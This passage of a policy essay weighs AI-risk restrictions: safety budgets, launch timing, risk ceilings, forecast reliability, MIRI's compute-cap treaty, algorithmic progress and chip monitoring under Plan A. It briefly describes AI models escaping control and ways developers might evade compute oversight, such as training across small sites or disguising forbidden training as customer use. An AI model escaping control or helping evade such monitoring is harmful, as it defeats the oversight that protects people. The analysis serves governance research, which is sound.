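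The limit weakens once we count future people. Adding one future generation, equal in size to the present population, raises the baseline optimal share from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Jones's equations imply that as we give the future more weight, the optimal share approaches all of income. The only remaining limit is that people with almost nothing to live on value an extra dollar enormously.

Jones asks how much to spend on safety research, not what to forbid. That spending creates little danger of its own, and his model assumes that somebody will build advanced AI. The model so supports a large safety budget much more directly than it supports a compute cap, and Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

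### The cost of delaying the benefits

A halt also delays any benefits of advanced AI, and for people alive now this delay might be the greatest harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what we wanted could cure most diseases and reverse ageing.

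In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be one third.

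Even with a threshold of 97%, launching at 96% may be a mistake, because waiting might make the launch safer. If safety improves over time, Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slowly to reduce the risk quickly. He expects safety research to be most productive just after the dangerous system is built, when researchers can test it. He therefore favours a "swift to harbor, slow to berth" approach, which means moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

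In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk and we count everyone who might ever live. The best delay can thus be months or centuries, depending on whose interests count. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads the 2026 paper as a case for acceleration and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

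Damon Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-off danger of launching advanced AI against the background risk that something else destroys humanity before the launch. The same loss appears on both sides, so its size cancels out, and the answer is finite even when the loss is enormous. As Bostrom summarises the result, humanity should stop waiting when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk.

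For example, suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year. If another year of research would cut the risk from AI from 10% to 9.5%, the chance of a safe launch rises from 90% to 90.5%, a proportional gain of about 0.56%, so waiting is worthwhile. If a year would only cut the risk from 5% to 4.95%, the proportional gain is about 0.05%, so launching now is better. Adding another 100 trillion future lives changes neither conclusion. But this limit on waiting depends only on the chance of survival, so if the background risk is tiny, the model justifies a very long wait, however much people suffer in the meantime.

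### Risk ceilings and speed limits

Regulators could also limit the danger itself. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed capping the existential risk each leading company may create, for example at 1% a month. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both such a cap and a deadline, meaning a maximum delay short enough to keep a rival from overtaking.

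In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, improving its AI and safety research. Safety research produces knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats the top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe before it gets there. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so the company can take at most 30 months.

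To stay under the ceiling, the company must make its final model about 57 times less dangerous than it would be without safety research, which means halving the danger almost six times. Even with all its computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes at least 17.2 months. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no rule could meet both commitments. At 69% of the assumed productivity, one policy that works is to do only safety research for a year, then repeat the original development path with most computing power still going to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two.

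Gan also calculates the value of one more month of pause:

value of a month = (knowledge gained) × (danger still ahead) − (danger of standing still).

The last term accounts for the risk that a paused company's current model, which is still running, escapes control. The value is strongly positive at the start of the 18 months. It falls as the models get more dangerous and less of the path remains, and turns negative at month 15.9. After that, a pause at the usual level of safety research makes catastrophe *more* likely. Here too, both sides of the sum are dangers of the same kind, so the stopping point does not depend on how bad extinction would be.

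This seems to contradict Bostrom, who wants the pause to come late, but the disagreement is about safety research. In the baseline, Gan assumes that a month of research is equally productive at any stage and that its results carry over fully to stronger models. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and half of the knowledge becomes obsolete along the way, the best start for a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. If safety research produces nothing, some slowdowns are harmful. For example, minimum shares for safety and customers, which slow development by a year, would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

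Gan does not say how much risk reduction a given loss of services is worth. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, avoids the question by capping the loss of services and minimising the risk within that cap. With a cap of 11.5% of what customers would otherwise receive during the period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The cap does limit restrictions, and people who disagree about the risk can all check whether a policy stays within it. But they will disagree about how large it should be, and someone who thinks the risk is still 51% when the cap is reached will want to raise it.

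In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who knows less than the company it regulates. The company's technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody can undo its spread. People learn which it is partly by scaling it up and partly by waiting. The company gains more than society if things go well, or suffers less if they go badly, so it takes too many risks.

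The regulator first works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. It then sets that path as the maximum speed, revises it as evidence arrives, and lets the company go slower. Because the company is more willing to take risks than society is, any choice it makes to go slower also benefits society. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best guaranteed outcome across everything the company might know and all the preferences they allow it to have. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, it is also the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

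These are strong results about the *form* of a restriction, but they don't settle how strict it should be. The regulator still needs a starting belief about how likely the technology is to be harmful, and a finite measure of the harm. If the harm were near-infinite at any scale, the speed limit would be zero until enough time had passed to remove almost all doubt. Koh and Sanguanmoo give no numbers and leave the level of the limit to democratic deliberation. They think the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and developers have learned a lot from building them. Someone who thinks the danger would come without warning would agree that developers have learned a lot, but would give very little weight to the lack of significant harm so far.

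### Counting tyranny as a cost

Δ*q* was small in the worked example, but critics of strict controls think it could be the most important term in the sum, for the reason thedavidsj gave about whoever controls the world's compute. Bostrom also lists a shift towards totalitarianism among the ways a pause could go wrong, along with a temporary halt becoming a permanent ban. Matthew Barnett, another critic of long pauses, thinks they would need something like a police state.

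Suppose a worldwide halt to AI development would cut the probability of extinction by 2 percentage points, but the body enforcing it would have a 1% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny as bad as extinction. The halt would reduce the total risk by 1 point. If the chance of tyranny were 3% instead, the halt would increase the total risk by 1 point, and a government should reject it even if it had no other drawbacks.

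This helps with the problem of fanaticism. A larger loss outweighs ordinary costs such as lower growth, but it can't outweigh a permanent tyranny, because the value of the future is at stake there too. In the earlier table, the halt passed when we multiplied the loss by 1,000 because it removed 0.05 points of risk and created 0.03. If it created 0.06 instead, it would fail at any value of *L*. The remaining comparison is essentially Steel's consistency test, using estimated probabilities instead of a ranking of the evidence.

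Tyranny need not be as bad as extinction, since people would still be alive and a future generation might overthrow it. If tyranny destroys a fraction *f* of what extinction would, then the halt reduces the expected loss when Δ*p* > *f* × Δ*q*. With a 2-point cut in extinction risk and a 3% chance of tyranny, the halt is worth considering only if *f* is less than two thirds. People who agree on every probability could still disagree about this fraction, and research on AI would not settle their disagreement.

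The argument applies much more strongly to some measures than to others. It is hard to see how a disclosure rule could lead to permanent tyranny, but a single body that controlled the world's most powerful computers plausibly could. International cooperation doesn't clearly solve the problem. Bostrom points out that a national moratorium with an exemption for the military could increase the risk of an AI-assisted coup. A tightly enforced global ban might avoid that risk, but no country could then continue development, so the ban would be more likely to become permanent.

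Critics should also accept that restrictions may reduce the risk of tyranny as well as extinction, if a few companies or officials could use unrestricted AI to seize power. Δ*q* should therefore be the *net* change in the risk of tyranny, which could be negative for some measures. Someone who treats every conceivable path from a licensing office to a world dictatorship as a decisive objection to restrictions is also being fanatical, in the other direction.

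### Whether the probabilities are good enough

So far, the rule has needed a probability of catastrophe, and the people who disagree most about restrictions also disagree about that probability. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use such estimates at all. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic.

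- **From past cases.** Insurers predict car accidents from records of similar drivers. Nothing in the record resembles extinction by AI closely enough to do the same.
- **From a theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory of how AI will develop and how people will govern it.
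- **From judgement.** The forecaster offers a considered guess. These guesses differ enormously.

Their main evidence for the disagreement is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. Among forecasters with excellent records on other questions, the median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

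Trusting whoever has the best record is unlikely to settle this, because Narayanan and Kapoor show that records are almost useless for very rare events. If one forecaster always gives the correct probability, and another does the same except that she never goes below 1%, the second will put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%. Telling the two apart from their scores with reasonable confidence would take around 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and a trillion under another. This is a serious problem for the marginal rule, because the case for the last and most burdensome measures may depend on very small changes in probability.

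They also argue that a liberal democracy cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". The state owes an explanation to the people a restriction would harm, such as developers who would benefit from open-weight models, and a forecaster's hunch is not enough. They think governments should instead choose policies that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

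That last recommendation is itself a strict limiting principle. It amounts to setting Δ*p* at zero and checking whether the measure's other benefits exceed its cost. People with very different views of the risk could apply it, and it would exclude nearly every restriction discussed here. But both results follow from giving no weight to the possibility that the risk is substantial, so a government applying the principle would choose the same policies whether it faced a 0.01% risk or a 10% risk.

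In a comment beneath the essay, a reader replies that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or, as Narayanan and Kapoor also claim, that they "are likely to increase x-risk". And if policies should be helpful when the risk is negligible, they should arguably be helpful when it is high too. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that the burden of proof falls more heavily on advocates of restriction, because they want to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable default for choosing between two guesses, but it doesn't justify treating one of them as zero.

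In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson argues that the principle about reasonable disagreement would invalidate a large share of existing law. Governments regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification even though they can only estimate the dangers. He is right that the principle is too strong as stated, since reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many ordinary laws. A more plausible, weaker version is that the state owes people a better explanation the more a measure burdens them and the more unevenly the burden falls. This version would not block a disclosure rule, but anyone proposing a thirty-year halt would need a very good explanation.

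Tokson also argues that forecasters can break the risk into parts that do have precedents. They can use AI's progress so far to estimate the chance that developers build AI more capable than humans, the misbehaviour of existing systems to estimate the chance that it pursues the wrong goals, and the fate of species displaced by humans or invasive animals to estimate the chance that it wipes us out. They can then multiply the three chances to estimate the overall risk.

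Breaking the risk into three parts and multiplying their probabilities makes a forecast easier to criticise, which partly meets the demand for an explanation, but it does little to narrow the range of estimates. Suppose reasonable estimates run from 30% to 95% for the first part, from 5% to 60% for the second and from 5% to 50% for the third. The product could then be anywhere from 0.075% to 28.5%, a factor of 380. The first part has become much less speculative since 2024, as AI has overtaken experts in more fields, but the other two remain very hard to estimate.

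When probabilities are unreliable, it is better to solve the marginal rule for the level of risk at which a measure becomes worth its cost. In the earlier example, disclosure removed 30% of the original risk, licensing 15%, the cap 8% and the halt 5%. The break-even points below assume that those proportions, the costs and the new risks stay the same.

| Measure | Worth adopting if the original risk exceeds | Forecasts from the 2022 tournament that exceed it |
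|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.02% | Median forecaster (0.38%), median AI expert (3%) |
| Licensing | 0.33% | Median forecaster (narrowly), median AI expert |
| Compute cap | 0.88% | Median AI expert |
| Thirty-year halt | 6.6% | Only the more worried AI experts (12% at the upper quartile) |

Two people who will never agree on the risk can still accept a table like this and find that they both support the first two measures. Their dispute about the other measures then narrows to whether the risk is above or below 6.6%.

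The break-even points depend on estimates of how much each measure would achieve, and the estimates used here are invented. Another of the essay's readers points out that policymakers need to know how much a particular intervention would change the probability of doom, not just the overall probability. We can calculate the risk from an asteroid if nobody does anything, but there is no clear equivalent for AI because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. Anyone justifying a restriction by its expected benefit therefore has to show how much safer it would make us than the precautions developers would take anyway.

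## Caps on computing power and the pressure to lower them

A cap on computing power avoids some of the problems with relying on probabilities. Governments would still argue about the risk when setting the cap, but inspectors would then only have to count FLOP. A cap also leaves nearly everyone unaffected, because very few organisations can afford the largest training runs. Enacted laws mostly use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, whereas a cap forbids any training run above it.

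Caps on computing power have precedents in arms control. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a 150-kiloton bomb is as destructive now as it was then, while developers can get a more capable AI model from the same amount of computing every year. A fixed cap on computing therefore gives less protection each year.

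### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that shows how a strict cap might work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Its main limits are:

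| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Training | From 10^22 FLOP up to the ban | US and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
| Training | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Keeping AI chips outside a monitored facility | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Ban |

An H100-equivalent is any hardware as fast as one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

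The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At realistic efficiency, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored set of chips of this size could therefore train a small model without permission, but would find it impractical to train a forbidden one.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' abilities directly, but they cap the computing used in training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10^24 FLOP in training. The treaty they propose would let people keep running those models but not train them much further.

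Other supporters of a cap would put it much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a figure. MIRI's is the lowest, another is 10^25, and two are 10^27, including the one in *Keep the Future Human*. Supporters of a cap thus differ by a factor of 1,000 over its level, so the case for having one does not settle how strict it should be.

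The treaty also lets the head of its technical body immediately change the training thresholds, the chip limit and the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The changes would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved them, and at first the council would consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. This process is a serious check on officials who panic, but it only partly meets the requirement that a rule specify in advance what can change its limits and by how much. Tests of newly trained models would inform any change, but the treaty sets no minimum for the cap, so the two governments could agree to lower it to 10^20 FLOP without breaking the treaty.

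### The eight-chip limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a lower cap on chips on the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000. They argue that if the limit is too low, a few people will make less progress on interesting projects, but if it is too high, "everyone dies". They therefore see little point in working out exactly how large a data centre can be before it becomes risky.

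A small extra chance of preventing extinction, when only a few people lose anything, is a good reason to prefer a limit of eight chips to one of 16, but it is just as good a reason to prefer four to eight, or one to four. This reasoning applies the marginal rule with a nearly infinite loss on one side. The losses on the other side grow as the limit falls. A limit of eight chips affects some small laboratories and a few rich hobbyists, while a limit of a fraction of one chip affects millions of people with gaming computers. But the argument does not specify how large these losses must be to outweigh a small extra chance of preventing extinction.

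Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because lower caps would be even harder to enforce, though they accept that officials might have to reduce the number to eight. Intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000, but sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Feasibility does restrict how low the cap can go, but it would restrict it less if inspectors got better at finding chips.

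### How fast a fixed cap loses its effect

The main reason to lower a cap is *algorithmic progress*, meaning better methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once needed *N* FLOP would need *N* / 3^*t* FLOP after *t* years.

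We can use this to work out when one chip could do what 16 do at the start:

16 / 3^*t* = 1, so *t* = ln 16 / ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years.

We can also work out when a capability that first needed 10^24 FLOP would need only 10^22, the level at which oversight begins:

10^24 / 3^*t* = 10^22, so *t* = ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

By then, 16 unmonitored chips could produce in a week a model that would have taken them two years when the treaty began. To restore the original protection, officials would have to cut both the cap and the chip limit by a factor of 100. The new chip limit would be about a sixth of one H100, roughly the speed of a top gaming graphics card. Starting with a limit of eight chips instead of 16 would delay this by only seven and a half months.

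Meanwhile, the same cap would become more of a burden. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing power used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If companies would otherwise have kept up that pace, a fixed cap would block more of their planned training each year, even as it prevented less of the harm its supporters feared.

### Newer estimates of algorithmic progress

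The threefold estimate comes from a study of language models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Some later work reaches a similar figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025), for example, estimates that the cost of running models has fallen about threefold a year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

A month after the treaty appeared, MIRI's technical governance team published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how fast the computing needed to match an existing capability falls. This rate matters for a cap because it determines how soon a small group could copy what only a large company could do before. For a given score on a set of standard tests, the paper identifies the models that reached it with the least computing so far and tracks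 how fast that minimum fell. Across different scores, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, the author gives a best guess of 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that the method is unreliable, because one version of the analysis found almost no progress at one score and more than 19,000-fold progress a year at another. Developers may also have tuned newer models for the tests. Both are strong reasons to distrust the 60-fold figure, but the same reader agreed that threefold is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

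The research group Epoch AI also thinks the evidence is poor. Its review of the published estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. The table shows how much these differences matter to the treaty.

| Annual fall in the computing needed | Until one chip matches 16 | Until a 10^24 capability needs 10^22 FLOP |
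|---|---|---|
| 2× (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | 4.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 3× (the treaty) | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1.2 years | 2.0 years |
| 20× (MIRI's later best guess) | 11 months | 18 months |
| 60× (MIRI's higher result) | 8 months | 13 months |

All of these times assume that research continues as before, but a cap might slow it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured progress may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over an older design was about sixfold in training runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10^16. Developers who could not build larger models would miss the larger gains. Related work described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*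 found that researchers needed a lot of computing power to develop and test the most important advances.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants a cap without a ban on research. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. Developers can also improve small models in other ways, such as better data or distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early case in which distillation preserved 97% of a model's capabilities using 3% of the original computing power. Since the treaty would leave many large models in use, people could continue to train small models on their outputs.

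### Lower caps, home computers or a ban on research

As algorithms improve, governments that want to keep the same level of protection can lower the cap, monitor ordinary computers or stop the research. Lowering the cap only works for a while, because a low enough cap applies to home computers, which governments would then have to monitor.

MIRI rejects that outcome. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable" even if it worked. They therefore accept a ban on some research, although they call restricting research "normally a bad idea". They also worry that a sudden breakthrough could make the cap ineffective with little warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

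Governments could also decide in advance to let the cap lapse once monitoring large data centres was no longer enough, which would be after about four years at the treaty's estimate of progress and two at Epoch AI's. This would be a limiting principle, because it rules out both the monitoring of home computers and the research ban. People who think a few years of safety research would remove most of the danger should find it attractive. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want a treaty that could last for decades, until its conditions for lifting the restrictions are met.

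Besides algorithmic progress, ways of improving a finished model also create pressure to lower the caps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a threshold for training computation does not count the computing a finished model uses to work through a problem, although more of it can make the model much more capable. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, typically needs less than 1% of the computing used in its original training. MIRI's lower threshold for the further training of existing models partly addresses fine-tuning, but the treaty has no equivalent cap on the computing a finished model may use on a problem.

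*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) considers what governments could do if developers learned to train a dangerous model across many small sites, each within the legal limit. Governments could restrict the memory of unmonitored chips. If this failed, they could lower the limit on chips, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search for the sites. These steps resemble the escalation that Haldar predicted, although Barnett supports restrictions and co-wrote the treaty.

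Peter Barnett concludes that governments should act early, because early restrictions can be less intrusive. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Before a dangerous model exists, governments can concentrate on large data centres. Afterwards, they would have to control every small group of chips that could run a copy, and they could not verify that everyone had deleted the model. This is a strong argument for a cap that prevents a dangerous model from being built, but if the cap only delays it, people may end up with both the early restrictions and the intrusive ones.

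His argument also makes it harder to say when a cap is low enough. He thinks there are no clear "points of no return", and that we may discover a dangerous threshold only after passing it. He therefore recommends acting before the signals are clear, but someone could give the same reason for each later reduction in the cap.

### Keeping the research ban narrow

The treaty restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make compliance harder to verify. This includes research on better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, better ways to make AI chips, and more powerful or efficient chip designs. The treaty explicitly permits research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling. Officials would decide which restricted research to ban and which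 to allow under monitoring.

Developers who trained models above 10^22 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. To find such research directly, governments could interview AI researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because few people can advance the field. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, although about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The companies that make the relevant hardware employ around a million people, so Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring companies instead of individuals for chip research.

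These provisions limit the ban. A hospital could develop software to read X-rays, and a government could not use the treaty to stop it merely by pointing out that AI is dangerous. People who disagree about the risk could also agree on many cases, since a more efficient AI chip is on the list whether or not they think it is dangerous.

The boundary between general methods and particular applications is less clear. Someone who finds a cheaper way to train a model to read X-rays may have found a cheaper way to train any model. The treaty would also forbid people to fund, teach or publish prohibited research, so officials would have to decide which lectures and papers crossed the line. They could also redraw the categories as conditions changed, and the accompanying notes mention brain-inspired AI and some research on consumer hardware as possible additions. The research ban therefore has the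 same weakness as the cap, because officials can tighten it and the treaty does not limit how far.

The ban would have to work extremely well to stop the cap from falling. Suppose that governments want the limit of 16 chips to last for thirty years before one chip can do the same work. If the computing needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then

*r*^30 < 16, so *r* < 1.10.

Under a ban, efficiency could grow by less than 10% a year instead of tripling. A ban that only halved the rate of progress would extend the period from two and a half years to five. Peter Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. AI companies are already trying to automate that research.

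### A pause while computing power grows

Even if the treaty stopped all open research on algorithms, a country could cheat, and more chips would let it cheat faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Neither may train more capable models, but both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months.

If the lagging country starts a secret programme on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7, because a later programme would have more computing power. The visible gap between the countries stays the same, but the leader has less time to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

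Let *w* be the time available to respond, in months, and *m* the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret programme. An agreement can work only if

ξ / *w* ≤ *m* ≤ *G* / η,

where ξ measures the temptation to cheat, *G* is what a country gains from the agreement, and η is the cost of monitoring. The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most that a country will pay for.

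In Gan's example, ξ is 0.383, *G* is 1.5 and η is 27, so both conditions can hold only if the response time is at least 6.9 months. The response time falls below that after 18.9 months, and from then on neither country would find the necessary monitoring worth its cost. If both countries also do safety research and can verify each other's, the agreement can last 25.5 months. It can last 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, but cannot work at all if monitoring costs twice as much.

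Gan chose the values of *G* and η as illustrations, so these dates are not forecasts, and they are less convincing than the mechanism. A pause becomes harder to police as countries add chips, which is a problem for long pauses such as the five-year one in Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. A limit on total computing power would stop the response time from shrinking, and MIRI's treaty would let its governing council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. Governments would adopt this further restriction to keep the earlier ones working.

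The model does limit monitoring, because countries reject monitoring that burdens them more than the agreement benefits them. But this limits only what governments would accept, and a government that thought the agreement was preventing extinction might accept a great deal.

### Matthew Barnett's argument about indefinite pauses

Matthew Barnett warns of a worldwide police state that would enforce a pause with no fixed end date. In 2023, he put the chance that society would hold back advanced AI in this way for more than ten years at between 10% and 50%. Governments might pass an explicit ban, keep extending a temporary one, or make the rules so strict that nobody could comply. In 2011, for example, Germany imposed a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett acknowledges that other moratoriums, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research,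 ended quickly.

He argues that a country that broke the pause could become enormously rich by using AI in place of human labour. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, though the temptation to become one is much smaller, so he thinks a lasting pause would need very strong global coordination, and probably a world government.

That government would then have to deal with falling costs. Based on one estimate of how much computing the human brain does, developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, which is also MIRI's cap. In 2023, this much computing cost around $1 million. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban on hardware made it about ten times more expensive, a decade of progress could cancel the increase. Algorithms also improve through small experiments and published papers, and to stop that, the authorities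 would have to police what we ordinarily consider free speech.

Barnett says his conclusion is uncertain, and he does not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting a police state. He would even accept one if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he did not think the arguments for catastrophe had met that standard.

The argument is strongest against a cap on training that leaves chips and algorithms free to improve. Supporters of a long halt reply that governments could stop those improvements too. Better chips come from a few very expensive factories, and large advances in algorithms may depend on industrial investment. If governments stopped both early enough, nobody could train a superintelligence on a laptop, and governments would have no reason to watch everyone who owned a laptop. They could also require expensive AI chips to run only approved code, as many phones and game consoles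 already do.

One difficulty with this reply is that it is unclear how much AI progress depends on small-scale research. Governments restrict the design of nuclear weapons, but scientists can freely publish basic research on lasers that might one day make it cheaper to enrich uranium. If equally basic work in computer science could make AI much cheaper to train, governments would have to restrict a great deal of it or accept that the halt might fail. If most progress needs large laboratories, governments could leave independent researchers mostly alone. The work on scale-dependent progress gives some support to the view that large laboratories are needed, but not enough for anyone to rely on for decades.

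Halting progress in chips and algorithms is a further restriction, but it could still support a limit, because it would restrict a few companies and a fairly small number of researchers to avoid monitoring billions of people. The limit could be that governments may restrict the makers of advanced AI but may not monitor ordinary people's computers, even if the cap fails without such monitoring. This rules out a measure that somebody might realistically propose, and people can apply it whatever they think of the risk. It also doesn't change as algorithms improve, provided that "ordinary people's computers" has a fixed definition.

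The last part of the principle is the hardest to accept. Without it, the case for monitoring homes would return as soon as the research ban failed. Scher and colleagues do not adopt such a principle, but they do not treat every extra precaution as compulsory. They decline to call for destroying all AI chips, although doing so might mean that a country would need a decade or more to build a superintelligence after breaking the treaty. They also accept that world leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of a secret project and the risk of abandoning the treaty. But they would keep the chips partly because they are optimistic about verification. If verification failed, they would find it difficult to explain why people should keep their privacy if that meant a 10% chance of extinction, a risk they call unacceptable.

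## Monitoring AI chips and the dispute over surveillance

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US-China deal, would monitor the makers and owners of AI chips but mostly leave ordinary people's computers alone. Supporters regard the chip rules as routine industrial regulation, while critics see them as the foundation of a surveillance state. The two sides partly address different issues, since supporters mostly discuss who owns the chips and critics mostly discuss what people will do with them.

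### How the chip rules would work

The plan appeared in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year story in which the two countries agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence. *AI 2040* warns that the race could end either in human extinction or with a handful of people controlling the only superintelligent AI. It recommends the plan but does not predict that governments will adopt it.

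Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the writing without being one of the named authors, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal has to be "trustless". Each country must be able to rely on it even while expecting the other to cheat as much as it can. He gives more detail in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Together, the two essays describe these steps:

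1. Factories that make AI chips register with the government, accept inspectors and sell only to licensed customers. Auditors from both countries check where new chips go.
2. Customers such as Google also register and accept inspections. They need further permission to resell chips.
3. The two governments trace the chips already in use through sales records and by finding large data centres, which are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could locate 98.5% of them.
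4. Owners move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", which must be very secure against cyberattack. Each country can send auditors to the other's sites.
5. The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either government halt them at any time. Until that software is ready, data centres use cruder off switches.
6. Any data centre that trains AI enters basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database.
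7. The data centre must also be able to prove that it is running the code it claims to run.

The last step is the most demanding. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one way to do it and says that checking only totals, such as the FLOP used to train a model or the share of computing that goes to training, will probably not be enough. A developer might, for instance, disguise forbidden training as ordinary customer use. Inspectors therefore need some access to the work itself, which causes most of the worry about privacy.

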